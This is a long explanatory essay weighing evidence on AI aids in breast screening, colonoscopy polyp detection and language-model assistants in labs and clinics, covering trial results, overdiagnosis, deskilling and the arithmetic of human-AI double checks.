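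Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual one. The AI group included every examination where at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled 2.5% fewer women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

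Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing a viewer, and some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put too many healthy women in the AI group. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned the rise in recalls into a small fall.

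Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan because of the selection bias, which they call severe. They checked the new method by looking for an effect where AI could not have had one, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval for that check ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it could have missed a substantial bias. AI probably did help, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than one might expect from such a large study.

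The safety net offers more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which seems too strong because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The result is still more promising than CAD's, at about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown compared with one for every few thousand marks.

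### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it usually leads to treatment that cannot help the woman. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so each of these cancers counts as a success in the detection rate.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and in some women never will. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without, a difference that accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and chance could explain that increase. CAD had a similar effect in Lehman and colleagues' study, where radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 with it and 0.9 without. This is probably partly because DCIS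 often appears as specks of calcium, which software finds more easily than soft masses.

MASAI's results are more reassuring, since AI helped radiologists find a larger share of invasive cancers but not of in-situ ones. The European expert panel says most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of benefit. The panel may be right, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm.

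The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't settle the question either. That percentage, the sensitivity, is calculated from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers:

sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still be 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer detected had been harmless.

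Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The other extra cancers would have come to light later or never. The next round of screening can help show which. If AI finds cancers early, that round should find fewer in the AI group. If later rounds never offset the extra cancers in this way, overdiagnosis becomes the likely explanation.

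### One radiologist or two

Whether the software looks useful also depends on how many radiologists it is compared with. The English trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it. For most of the 31,057 women, staff used both methods on the same images. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with CAD found 198.

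CAD appeared able to replace a second radiologist in England, although it added almost nothing to a single radiologist's reading in America. Both results can be true, because the English trial had no group in which one radiologist worked alone. That radiologist might have found nearly as many cancers unaided, in which case one radiologist using CAD could match two radiologists even if CAD contributed little.

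The table also includes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm that compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes the study.

| Study | Baseline | With software | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | One radiologist | One, with CAD | 1% more | 32% more |
| Lehman and colleagues | One radiologist | One, with CAD | No difference | About the same |
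| English trial | Two radiologists | One, with CAD | 0.5% fewer | 15% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | One, plus AI | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| MASAI | Two radiologists | One or two, with AI | 29% more | Slightly more |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Two, at least one with AI | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer |

None of these studies compares modern AI with one radiologist working alone, which is the comparison an American clinic needs. The benefit there might be larger, because a lone radiologist misses more cancers that the software could find, or smaller, because nobody else would notice when the software had misled the radiologist. False alarms are also a bigger problem in America. Radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study wrongly recalled about 86 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in MASAI.

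Radiologists without CAD found 87.3% of cancers in the American study, and two radiologists found 73.8% in the Swedish trial. These percentages are not directly comparable because the American study counted missed cancers for at most a year after screening, whereas the Swedish trial counted them for about two years. Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers and lowers the percentage, even if the radiologists are equally good.

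### Sweden adopts, Britain tests

In Sweden, some regions and hospitals have made their own decisions about using AI in breast screening. Capio St. Göran, the Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD, introduced it in 2023. In May 2025, Sjödin (2025) listed six regions that were going to follow: Skåne, Värmland, Halland, Jämtland, Västernorrland and Västerbotten. The National Board of Health and Welfare was still running a preliminary study, which AI Sweden expected to help the Board develop guidelines.

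Capio St. Göran and the six regions made these plans before MASAI had reported on interval cancers. Staffing was one reason. Jonas Söderberg, a medical official in Värmland, told the imaging company Sectra that a shortage of mammography radiologists was the main reason for turning to AI. If a region can't find two radiologists for every image, the realistic alternative to AI may be long delays, and it takes less evidence to justify AI over long delays than over two radiologists.

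Britain has put the burden of proof on AI. A review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, concluded in 2021 that the evidence was "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for reading mammograms. The committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) gives some of the reasons. Extra recalls make women anxious, and the follow-up tests need far more staff than reading the images does. If AI led to more recalls, it could save time for the people who read mammograms but create more work for the staff who do the follow-up tests.

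The British trial, EDITH, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, though the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported plans to start in April 2025. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three groups with a total of 660,000 women, and at least one person reads every image in each group. In the first group, two people read each image. In the second, AI replaces one of them, and in the third, AI decides whether one or two people should read each image.

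To succeed, AI must detect at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and add no more than two recalls per 1,000. The recall limit may be difficult to meet, since recalls rose by about two per 1,000 in MASAI's interim results. The first analysis will not include interval cancers, which take three years to count. Even after three years, 220,000 women per group may be too few to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

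The health service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present method, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to the same article. If MASAI's rates applied to them, AI would prevent about 440 interval cancers for each year of use, but MASAI's confidence interval allows for a range from 1,300 fewer interval cancers to 670 more. These figures are rough, partly because British women wait three years between screenings and so have more time to develop interval cancers.

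Britain's caution was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because the best trial since then favours AI. Still, the EDITH trial seems worth running before a national rollout removes the comparison group. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

Companies will probably have replaced the versions tested in EDITH by the time the trial reports, as has already happened with the program used in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but did not give it to any more of the interval cancers. If Britain insisted on a completed trial of the current version, it could never adopt AI. EDITH's researchers also plan to compare the programs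 on stored mammograms and develop a way to monitor AI after a national rollout, which would let the health service check new versions without repeating the trial.

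## Computer-aided detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, often from a type called an adenoma, so removing adenomas can prevent cancer. Doctors miss about a quarter of growths, according to The Hospitalist (2025).

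Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It is an AI aid because developers train it on images from past examinations. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it. In *The AI in the room*, an article from the British and Irish surgeons' association ASGBI, the writer admits to "a flash of irritation" when the software first marked a flat growth the writer had just passed over. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't find a growth behind a fold the doctor never looked behind.

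Researchers have tested computer-aided detection in more than 40 randomised trials, several times as many as for the fetal monitor. Expert panels that read those trials reached different conclusions, largely because the trials counted adenomas rather than cancers.

### More adenomas, most of them small

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a surrogate outcome, used in place of bowel cancer, which matters more but takes longer to measure. It is a reasonable surrogate because patients whose doctors have low detection rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds one tiny adenoma and misses a large one scores the same as a doctor who finds both.

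The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, gives pooled results from 44 trials with over 30,000 patients. Advanced growths are the ones most likely to become cancer.

| Share of colonoscopies with at least one | Without the aid | With the aid | Pooled ratio (95% interval) |
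|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Polyp with no potential for cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |

Doctors found an average of 0.65 adenomas per colonoscopy without the aid and 0.87 with it, but the number of advanced adenomas they found rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. On those averages, about one in 22 of the extra adenomas was advanced.

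The gain may be smaller still where doctors are already good at finding adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 people at Taiwanese hospitals with high detection rates. Colonoscopy with the aid was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy. The aid raised detection significantly only among people with a positive stool test, in an exploratory subgroup analysis, and most of the extra adenomas found in that group were tiny.

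Researchers simulated 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years after a colonoscopy to estimate the aid's effect on cancer. For every 10,000 people, the aid reduced bowel cancers from 82 to 71 and deaths from 15 to 13. It also put 635 more people on a schedule of follow-up colonoscopies, or 58 for each cancer prevented and over 300 for each death prevented.

The simulation assumes that a higher detection rate prevents as much cancer whether it comes from software or from a better doctor. Clinical experts advising NICE, which issues guidance for the English health service, doubt this. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), they explained that the link between higher detection and less cancer was established before AI. It probably reflects better technique, which lets a doctor see more of the bowel wall, and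 software does not widen the view.

A rough check suggests that the doubt is serious. One of NICE's experts estimated that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. In 10,000 colonoscopies, the aid would reveal about 2,200 extra adenomas, about 100 of them advanced. If the other 2,100 were all under 5 mm, removing them would prevent about two cancers at most. To reach the predicted eleven, removing the 100 advanced adenomas would have to prevent the other nine, which means about one in eleven of them would have to become cancer within ten years if left in place. That is possible, but the figure of 100 is very uncertain.

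By the formula for trial size in the fetal monitoring case, a trial would need about 200,000 people, followed for ten years, to confirm the predicted fall from 82 to 71 cancers. It would need over a million to confirm the predicted fall in deaths. ACCEPT, a large trial of the aid in cancer screening, is still under way. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a recent review, finds no confirmed link yet between AI detection and fewer deaths.

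### One body of evidence, three recommendations

The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and a panel working with the medical journal BMJ reviewed the evidence together and used the same simulation. In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), the BMJ panel suggests not using the aid routinely. The *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) makes no recommendation. The European society based its statement on the BMJ panel's evidence, and its own panel voted 13 to 6 in favour of the aid, for screening and for people who have had polyps before.

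| Panel | Benefit | Burden | How it resolved the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Fewer cancers and deaths, from the individual patient's point of view | More follow-up colonoscopies, anxiety, overdiagnosis | Weakly against, because many patients would probably bear the burdens while the benefits are small and uncertain |
| AGA | Fewer cancers and deaths, with adenoma detection as an important surrogate | More follow-up colonoscopies, cost, use of staff and equipment | No recommendation, because certainty is very low and the trade-off is close |
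| European society | A chance of avoiding cancer or death, even if small | More follow-up colonoscopies, anxiety, overdiagnosis | Weakly in favour, because avoiding cancer matters more than avoiding the burdens |

Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who did not work on its guideline, told The Hospitalist that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical." That is true, but part of the disagreement is about a fact, namely what patients want. The European majority believed that most well-informed patients would want the aid, while the BMJ panel assumed preferences that weighed against it. According to the European statement, the BMJ panel had found no studies of patients' preferences about this aid. Researchers could show patients the figures, 11 fewer cancers and 635 more people in follow-up per 10,000, and ask whether they would want it.

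Panel membership may also have influenced the results. The BMJ panel had 11 healthcare providers, seven methodologists and three patients. The European society chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy who knew the aid from clinical work or research. It barred anyone with a financial interest in the products from voting, but people who spend their careers looking for polyps may still give more weight to finding them.

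All these recommendations allow individual choice, so they matter most for the patient or doctor without a strong opinion. The BMJ panel would leave the aid off for that patient, and the European society would switch it on. The AGA's position leaves each clinic with whatever it already has. It adds that clinicians should not feel obliged to use the aid, though it encourages them to start as the software improves. Kim's own practice group has the aid at its affiliated hospitals but has chosen not to install it at its endoscopy centres.

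In March 2026 NICE separated the default from the burden of proof by allowing English hospitals to use six of these products as options for four years, on condition that the manufacturers arrange further studies. These must cover detection by polyp size and type, later cancers, and how patients' care changes. NICE will check progress every year and may withdraw its permission. In its economic model, each product had a roughly even chance of being worth the money. Temporary permission makes sense when the odds are that close, provided that NICE is willing to end it.

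### What happened to unassisted detection in Poland

The pooled trial results can be misleading if using the aid changes how doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT.

The centres introduced the software in November and December 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was used, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust. The 19 doctors were very experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

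Before AI assistance was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (interval 11% to 47%).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to rely on the software and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Romańczyk said the study's result was a surprise, according to Fortune (2025). Yuichi Mori, another of the researchers, told Lenharo for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that no established remedy exists.

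The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Sánchez mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends. One large change was Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the unassisted patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for the change. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

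The fall was also uneven. The rate for five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply had an unusually good autumn, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

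It is also not clear that patients lost much. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per unassisted colonoscopy in both periods, though the numbers were too small to rule out a substantial change. Anyone who discounts the aid's benefit because the extra adenomas it finds are small should discount this harm for the same reason.

The speed of the fall in detection suggests a change in attention more than a loss of skill. To rule out other trends, Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' abilities are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, the software is unlikely to have destroyed those abilities in that time. Doctors who expect to have the software back the next day may just look less carefully when they work without it.

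### Later studies point the other way

In a Norwegian study of 5,013 colonoscopies, Pedersen and colleagues counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so smaller polyps didn't affect the results.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After losing the aid, the experienced doctors had 7% lower odds of finding such a polyp than before they got it (interval 24% lower to 12% higher). A lasting loss as large as the 31% in Poland therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors found no more polyps of this kind with the aid than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

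The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the aid is gone. That would help an ordinary hospital little, because if the aid broke down there, doctors would work without it for a day or two in the middle of routine use, much like the Polish doctors.

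*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, cites as reassuring a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after the aid was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. A large British study also measured detection before and after the aid was introduced, but NICE's committee thought that changes in the mix of patients made it hard to tell whether overreliance had affected the results. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against deskilling in colonoscopy.

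### Choosing the baseline

The Polish figures show how much depends on the comparison. With the aid on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies.

| Baseline for the aid's 25.3% | Detection rate | Apparent effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted days after the introduction | 22.4% | 13% more |
| Unassisted work before the introduction | 28.4% | 11% fewer |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but Budzyń and colleagues argue that a drop in unassisted detection may account for some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Such a drop would explain the whole gain in the pooled results if exposure to the aid had lowered unassisted detection from 44.7% to 36.7%, a relative fall of 18%, slightly less than the 21% in Poland.

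It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with the aid than they had before they started using it. The aid made no clear difference to the experienced doctors when measured against the same baseline.

Performance before adoption is the right baseline only if the patients and working conditions stay the same. If the fall in detection in Poland came from a different mix of patients, detection with the aid would have fallen too, and the fair comparison would be between aided and unaided colonoscopies in the later period. The ideal baseline is what these doctors would have found in the same patients if the software had never arrived. The best way to estimate this is to randomly assign whole hospitals to have the aid or not, and to measure both groups before and after.

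ACCEPT assigns patients by date, and doctors at the same centre work both with and without the aid. If relying on the aid lowers unassisted detection, the aid could appear in the trial to prevent cancers that the doctors would have prevented by themselves a few years earlier.

### If the aid is always there

Defenders of the aid can reply that lost skill matters only when the aid fails or is absent. Few people worry that drivers can no longer start a car with a crank. An invented example shows how strong the reply is. Before adoption, doctors at a hospital find adenomas in 30% of patients. Some years later they find them in 33% with the aid and 24% without it. A new trial there would report a gain of nine points, when the real gain is three. Still, patients are better off on average as long as the aid is nearly always on:

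break-even share of unassisted examinations = (with aid − before adoption) ÷ (with aid − without it now) = (33 − 30) ÷ (33 − 24) = one-third

If the aid is unavailable for 2% of examinations, the average detection rate is 32.8%, still above the original 30%. The few patients examined during a breakdown do worse than they would have before adoption.

The reply is weaker if doctors also become less careful while using the aid, because they still have to steer the camera, judge the boxes and notice growths that the software misses. If detection with the aid fell from 33% to 29%, the hospital would be worse off than before adoption even if the software never broke down, yet a trial would still show a detection rate five points higher with the aid than for unassisted doctors. The Polish rate of 25.3% with the aid, compared with 28.4% before it, is consistent with such a decline, though chance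 or the change in patients could explain it.

Doctors who train with the aid from the start have no earlier unaided performance to compare with, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising the aid for trainees because they gain most from it. A hospital could have its trainees do some supervised examinations with the software off and record their detection rates. NICE's list of the evidence it wants by 2030 does not include how well doctors perform without the aid. English hospitals that are about to install the software can still record their present detection rates, but they will not be able to measure them once it is in routine use.

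## Language-model assistants in clinics and laboratories

A language model is software that has been trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and comment on documents in ordinary language. The programs that read mammograms or mark polyps each do a single job, but a general language model can check a prescription or a plan for a chemistry experiment. Researchers disagree about whether to judge such a checker by its own accuracy or by how much safer a person becomes by using it.

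### The dispute over LabSafety Bench

LabSafety Bench, a benchmark published by Zhou and colleagues in 2026, tests how well language models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories, using multiple-choice questions and written scenarios about hazards and their consequences. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratory use, particularly for designing experiments or running them autonomously.

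Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that this treats the model as working alone. Radpour argues that laboratory accidents come mainly from human lapses such as fatigue, and that a tool which catches two hazards in three is useless only if the person catches none. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs, where static electricity had built up, as the kind of disaster that bad advice from a model could make worse. Radpour replies that people can overlook static even when no AI is involved, and that even a clumsy reminder might make them check again.

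Radpour's objection holds when a model checks a person's plans, just as a fixed threshold was the wrong test for the invented bleeding monitor. But Zhou and colleagues were also worried about models that run experiments, where there may be nobody to catch the other 30%.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on 164 laboratory tasks recorded by a robot's cameras, with questions about the dangers and the safe way to proceed. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 92%, GPT-5.2 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 77%. In a more open format, people scored 87%, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 Pro 53%. Both models would therefore pass a 70% threshold on the multiple-choice questions but fail it in the more open format.

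*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests broader laboratory judgement with 756 questions that experienced researchers wrote from real laboratory materials. A question might show the state of a sample and ask what has gone wrong or what to do next. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD participants averaged 45.9%, five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. The scores measure how well answers met the experts' criteria, not the share of hazards caught, and ten people is a small sample. Still, a 70% threshold on this test would have excluded the average PhD participant as well as both models. Companies have since released stronger models, which may no longer score below the PhD average.

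Medical benchmarks also use fixed thresholds. *HealthCraft* (2026) tested models on simulated emergency medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. Neither came near the 95% pass rate that the same research programme requires for deployment. The tests also left out the doctor whom such a model might advise.

### The arithmetic of a second check

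In Radpour's main example, a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is:

joint miss rate = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The person alone misses 20 hazards in 100, and the person and the AI together miss 6. An AI that catches only 60% of hazards would still reduce the misses to 8. The gain is larger for a tired person on a night shift who catches half the hazards, since the first AI would cut the misses from 50 to 15. This is a good reason to try an assistant first where unassisted people do worst.

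Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Radpour defends it by saying that a language model doesn't get tired, panic in an emergency or become used to bad practice. That is true, but some hazards are hard for everybody to recognise. An assistant that reads a chemist's notes also knows only what the chemist wrote down, so it can't warn about an unlabelled bottle that the chemist never noticed. If *r* is the correlation between the person's misses and the AI's, the formula becomes:

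joint miss rate = 0.06 + *r* × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.183*r*

At a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss about 15 hazards in 100. The AI still catches 70% of all hazards, but only about a quarter of those the person misses. With these detection rates, the correlation can't exceed 0.76, at which point the AI adds nothing because it misses every hazard the person misses.

The person must also act on the warnings. If the AI and the person miss hazards independently, then of every 100 hazards, the AI catches 14 that the person would have missed. If the person acts on half of those warnings, the joint miss rate is 13% instead of 6%.

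Finally, people may look less carefully when they expect the AI to find problems. If misses are independent and the person acts on every warning, the person's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to about 33% before the gain disappeared. That margin is wide, but it narrows quickly if the other assumptions also fail.

| Conditions | Hazards missed in 100 | Person's own detection rate at which the gain disappears |
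|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, all warnings acted on | 6 | 33% |
| Independent misses, half acted on | 13 | 69% |
| Correlation of 0.5, all acted on | 15 | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.5, half acted on | 18 | 77% |

In the last row, a drop of only three points in the person's detection rate would cancel the benefit. The last column assumes that the AI keeps catching the same share of whatever the person misses. This assumption may be too pessimistic, because a less attentive person will start to miss easy hazards that the AI can catch.

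Radpour accepts that the gain depends on people acting on the warnings, and calls deferring to wrong advice the most dangerous situation. But Radpour also asserts, without laboratory measurements to support it, that an advisory AI's errors remain "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses. The paper cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often a chemist and a language model overlook the same hazard.

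### What false alarms cost

Radpour calls a false alarm "an operational friction" and a missed hazard a catastrophe. That is usually fair for a single warning, but people judge later warnings by earlier ones, as pilots do when they ignore nuisance alerts near busy airports.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant checks 1,000 steps in a laboratory's experiments, of which 20 are hazardous. It flags 14 of the hazardous steps and 10% of the safe ones, which is 98 false alarms, so only one warning in eight is correct. If the researchers alone would miss 20% of the hazards, and their misses are independent of the assistant's, the assistant gives 40 warnings for each extra hazard it catches. The researchers could easily start to click past its warnings, and the share of hazards that the team misses would then rise back towards 20%.

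Sun and colleagues' results suggest this worry is realistic. Their results table appears to show that GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors in the laboratory scenes, the same rate as the AI in Radpour's example, but only 42% of the factors it listed were correct. People found 85%, and 90% of the factors they listed were correct.

A false alarm can also do harm directly. A chemist might stop a reaction at a point where stopping is dangerous, and a clinician might prescribe a drug that the patient doesn't need. An evaluation that counts only missed hazards would leave out both errors.

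### Who looks first

Safety engineers list the ways a new machine could hurt someone before anyone builds or sells it. Some now ask a language model to draft the list, then check it themselves. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can leave them worse off than working alone.

Siddique describes several effects that reinforce one another. The draft leads engineers to think in its categories, and they spend most of their time checking what it contains instead of looking for what it lacks. They doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI didn't list, and managers give them less time because the draft arrived so quickly. Siddique gives each effect an illustrative value and multiplies them:

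0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10

An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone now finds about a tenth of that, or 8.6%, among the hazards the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% by itself, the total is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

Siddique estimates that when the AI writes the first draft, the engineer and the AI together find 68% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the estimate rises to 90%. By Siddique's formula, an AI that writes the first draft would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself for the pair to match an unaided engineer. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which seems to be an arithmetic mistake.

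Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. The 90% estimate is also generous, because it leaves out the time pressure that Siddique expects to affect the engineer's first pass. If pressure lowered the engineer's own detection by 15%, the total would be 81%, slightly less than an engineer would detect working alone with enough time. The order of work probably matters, but a sensible order won't help much if the assistant becomes a reason to cut the engineer's hours.

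### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately included bad AI advice. The researchers, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and test results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They had no AI help on some cases, and on the rest they saw a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

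*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall means participants worried more about non-emergency patients than about emergencies.

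This is a serious problem for the independence assumption. Tested separately, the nurses and the AI seemed to complement each other, since the AI struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy. But when the nurses saw the AI's misleading predictions for those cases, they got them wrong too, so their errors became correlated with the AI's. The highlighted data did little to prevent this, even when it didn't support the prediction.

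If every prediction were either the best kind or the worst, nurses would still do better on average with the AI until between 31% and 41% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital's AI might well mislead less often than that. But an average treats all errors alike, and overlooking one dying patient does more harm than a few better ratings of stable patients can make up for.

Nearly all the participants were students, no real patients depended on them, and they saw the AI's prediction before making their own judgement. Experienced nurses might learn when to distrust an AI after working with it for months, though the researchers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

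Morey, Rayo and Woods propose that organisations test people and AI together before deployment, on difficult cases where the AI does well, poorly and somewhere in between, and report the results for each kind of case separately. They also warn against relying on fixes for individual faults, because users will still meet failures that no test found. Testing people and AI together is slower and costs more than running a benchmark, but it seems worth the expense for an aid that will influence thousands of decisions, because a benchmark of the AI alone could not have revealed the nurses' reaction.

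In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Combinations tended to do best when the person alone outperformed the AI alone. For an assistant that only advises, the relevant comparison is usually with people alone. But if the AI alone would outperform the pair, involving the person reduces accuracy somewhat and needs a separate justification.

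### A background check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. The clinician, Njeri, said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited the assistant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

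In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda switched to a version that runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice the clinician can open, and a red one is an alert the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision and usually writes something before the AI comments, which is the order Siddique recommends.

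Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the assistant. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had access, graded the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Kind of error | Without the assistant | With it | Relative reduction |
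|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

Clinicians made errors in a large share of visits with or without the assistant. By the same figures, the assistant prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

In the first month, clinicians with the assistant left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as clinicians without it, whose alerts Penda logged but did not show them. The assistant's effect grew after Penda had respected clinicians coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. A clinic that only installs the software may therefore see a smaller benefit.

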